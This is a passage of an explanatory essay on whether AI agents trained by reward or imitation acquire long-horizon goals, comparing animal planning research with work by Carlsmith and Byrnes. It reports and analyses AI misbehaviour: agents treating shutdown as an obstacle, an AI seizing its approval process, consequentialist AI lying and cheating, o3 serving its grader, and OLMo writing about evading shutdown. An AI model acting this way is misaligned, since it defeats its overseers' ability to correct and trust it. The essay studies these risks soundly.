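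Longer episodes would probably raise the risk, since they would give a model more practice at thinking about distant consequences. But Carlsmith points out that a month is very different from a trillion years. No training process can directly penalise a model for ignoring the distant future, because the results won't arrive before training ends.

Developers may want a model that pursues a long-term goal, such as maximising a company's profit over the next year. They can't wait for thousands of year-long training episodes to finish, but they could reward decisions that evaluators think will increase that profit. This might produce a model whose goal is the profit itself, or one whose goal is only to impress its evaluators. The evaluators would also find it hard to tell which long-term goal they were encouraging, since many goals could lead to the same sensible decisions today.

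All of this assumes that a model has goals in a fairly strong sense. Carlsmith uses the term "sphex-ish", after the digger wasp *Sphex*, for behaviour that seems to serve a goal but depends on brittle rules, like the goose's egg-rolling. He thinks people fall somewhere between such rules and the consistent pursuit of goals, and that advanced AI probably will too. If a model's behaviour comes from many separate habits, training can't simply extend one goal from an hour to a century. Similarly, a jay might foresee breakfast but be unable to plan for anything except food.

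### Long tasks and lasting wants

Some researchers expect agents that can finish long tasks to have long-horizon goals. Large projects run into unexpected problems, so an agent can succeed only if it returns to the same target after every setback. An observer could reasonably say that such an agent wants to reach the target, whatever is going on inside it. Agents that become much better at long tasks would then probably also want things more strongly in this sense. The target might not be the one that training rewarded, just as people invented contraception even though natural selection favoured having children. The agent might also treat an attempt to switch it off as one more obstacle.

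Critics reply that a system can finish a long task without having a long-term goal of its own. If someone repeatedly asks a model for the best next step towards a target, the model will work towards it, and if the person then names a different target, the model will work towards that one. Similarly, a manager with a ten-year plan can employ someone who never plans beyond the current week. A chess program steers towards checkmate whatever its opponent plays, but it does nothing to stop someone from ending the game early.

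Defenders of the link can answer that the whole system, including the model, its instructions and its notes, still pursues the target and could do great harm with a bad one. This is true, but people can redirect such a system by changing its instructions, whereas an agent with a long-horizon goal of its own would keep pursuing that goal after its instructions changed. The evidence so far favours the critics, because agents can now finish tasks that would take a person a week, yet researchers haven't found clear signs of goals that last beyond those tasks.

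Carlsmith gives an example in which a short-sighted AI does long-range work. Someone wants to make a billion dollars legally within a year and asks an AI for one step at a time. The AI cares only about whether the person approves of that step. If the person can recognise a good step even when they couldn't have thought of it, the AI's best way to win approval is to suggest steps that will work. The method fails if the person can't tell good steps from bad ones, or if the AI can seize control of the approval process.

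Carlsmith's *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* makes a related point against Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that the strange drives of powerful AI systems will lead to catastrophe. Carlsmith replies that people don't need to build AI with long-term motivations that would remain safe however hard the AI pursued them. But he expects strong commercial pressure to train AI for long-term aims, and notes that even safety training pushes in this direction, because a company wants its model to refuse to help with a bomb even if the bomb won't go off for ten years.

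### Planning learned from people

Another view, that even people have no general ability to plan far ahead, challenges the basis of the argument from animals. On this view, human long-term planning is a collection of habits that people learn from one another. A teenager applies to university because that is what people like them do at that age. Someone orders a cake a week in advance because they learned to from others. Reward could hardly have taught them this, since the cake arrives a week after the order. Over many generations, people copied the habits of those who succeeded, so the habits that spread look like the work of careful planners.

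If this is right, an animal with human intelligence but little interest in other people's approval would become very good at handling its immediate surroundings but would never make long-term plans. An AI agent would also be unlikely to develop long-term planning unless its training data contained examples of it or its training directly rewarded it. Language models that break a coding project into smaller tasks fit this view, because they learned from text in which people do the same.

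The main evidence for the social account is introspection, which is a poor guide to how the mind works. The delay between an action and its reward is also a less serious problem than it seems, because memory can connect the two. A person who enjoys a cake can remember ordering it, and a jay might connect the food it finds with its memory of hiding it. The Sokoban agent plans even though it had no one to copy, but its plans cover only a single puzzle, so the social account could still be right about plans that take months or years.

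Byrnes holds nearly the opposite view of brains. He thinks that people and animals owe their competence, including their ability to imitate, to reward. Suppose you see someone queue for a few minutes and get an ice cream. You learn that queueing leads to ice cream, but you join the queue only if you want some, or want to fit in. This account fits the chimpanzees that learned to work the peanut dispenser by watching others, since they wanted the peanuts.

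A language model needs no such motive, because it writes the words it predicts. Byrnes argues that nothing like this happens in a brain, because hearing a word and moving the mouth to say it are different processes. If he is right, language models learn their basic skills in a way that no jay, ape or person does, and we can learn little about them from the animal experiments.

Byrnes illustrates how much imitation matters with invented figures for a model's chance of writing a difficult mathematical proof. The chance is 10⁻⁵⁰ before training, 0.1% after the model learns to predict text, 1% after training on people's preferences and 30% after reward training on checkable problems. Imitation accounts for about 95% of the improvement when counted in powers of ten, but a user would notice the later training far more because it raises the success rate from 0.1% to 30%. Byrnes accepts that the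 balance could change if developers use much more reward training.

In his 2026 essay, Byrnes argues that an AI can achieve impressive things in only two ways. It can imitate people, in which case it also picks up their restraint, or it can have desires about the future and search for actions that fulfil them, which he calls consequentialism. He expects AI of the second kind to lie and cheat whenever that helps, unless someone finds a way to prevent it. The more a system learns from the results of its own actions, the less its original imitation of people will affect its behavior.

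Commenters on the essay questioned whether these are the only two ways. For example, people also learn from surprising events, which is neither imitating nor pursuing a goal. One commenter added that people interpret new experiences through values they already have, and that developers could keep training a model's character while it learns.

The experiments on reward training give each side some support. Later versions of OpenAI's o3 model sided more strongly with their grader, as Byrnes would expect. But by the end of its reward training, the OLMo model wrote about evading shutdown or deceiving people less often than before. Byrnes's argument is also more about ruthlessness than about time horizons. An agent that cared only about the next hour could still lie and cheat to get what it wanted in that hour.

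### Predictions for three kinds of agent

The animal results have three main readings. On the habit reading, the animals rely on inherited tendencies and associative learning. On the foresight reading, some animals represent future outcomes and act on them. On the culture reading, an animal may look a short way ahead by itself, but long-range planning has to come from others. The table shows what we would expect from AI agents if each reading also held for them.

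| Reading of the animals | Reward only | Imitation only | Imitation, then reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | Useful preparation without foresight, which often fails when outcomes change | Familiar steps of human plans, without foresight | Stronger versions of whichever copied habits earn reward |
| Foresight | Foresight over the spans that training rewards | No clear prediction | Copied plans, plus foresight that reward extends to new tasks |
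| Culture | Short plans at most | Human plans and goals, which vary with the text or character | Long plans built from human examples, with long-horizon goals only if the text or the reward encourages them |

None of the readings predicts that reward alone will produce long-horizon goals. The foresight reading comes closest, but even under that reading the animal results support only a longer planning horizon.

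The habit and culture readings can both be true. *Social learning through associative processes* (2019) proposes that animals learn from one another through ordinary associative learning combined with inherited tendencies. A young chimpanzee that copied its mother's termite fishing, and kept it up because it brought termites, would fit both readings.

The Sokoban results contradict the habit reading for agents trained by reward alone, because the agent's plans affect its moves. They fit the foresight reading, and also the culture reading if a plan for one puzzle counts as short. The CoinRun agents that ran past the coin may have learned only a habit, so whether reward training produces planning or only habit probably depends on the task and the network.

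The predictions about imitation have the weakest basis in the animal evidence, since no animal learns as a language model does. The results from language models fit the culture reading fairly well. Llama improved much more at the number game after seeing examples of checking and backtracking, and Claude's behaviour changed with the name of the character it was playing. But a model that chooses a rhyme before writing the line is doing more than repeating familiar steps, so the habit reading is too simple for at least some language models.

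Among the results for models that first imitate and then learn from reward, those for o3 are the hardest to classify. The model seems to have learned to serve its grader, a goal it is unlikely to have copied from people. The culture reading allows for this because training directly rewarded satisfying the grader, and the foresight reading allows for it because the model changed its behaviour to suit what it believed the grader would reward. Neither reading implies that the model has goals about what happens after the grader gives its score.

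A stronger test would use an agent trained by reward alone, with no human text. Researchers would put it in unfamiliar surroundings and let it give up reward in one episode to gain more in a later one. Some of Krueger's agents made a similar sacrifice, but their training had selected for it. An agent might instead make the sacrifice even though its training had never favoured it, and stop when researchers altered its internal representation of the later reward. Reward alone would then have produced a sacrifice that depends on the agent's representation of a later reward, which no animal experiment has shown.
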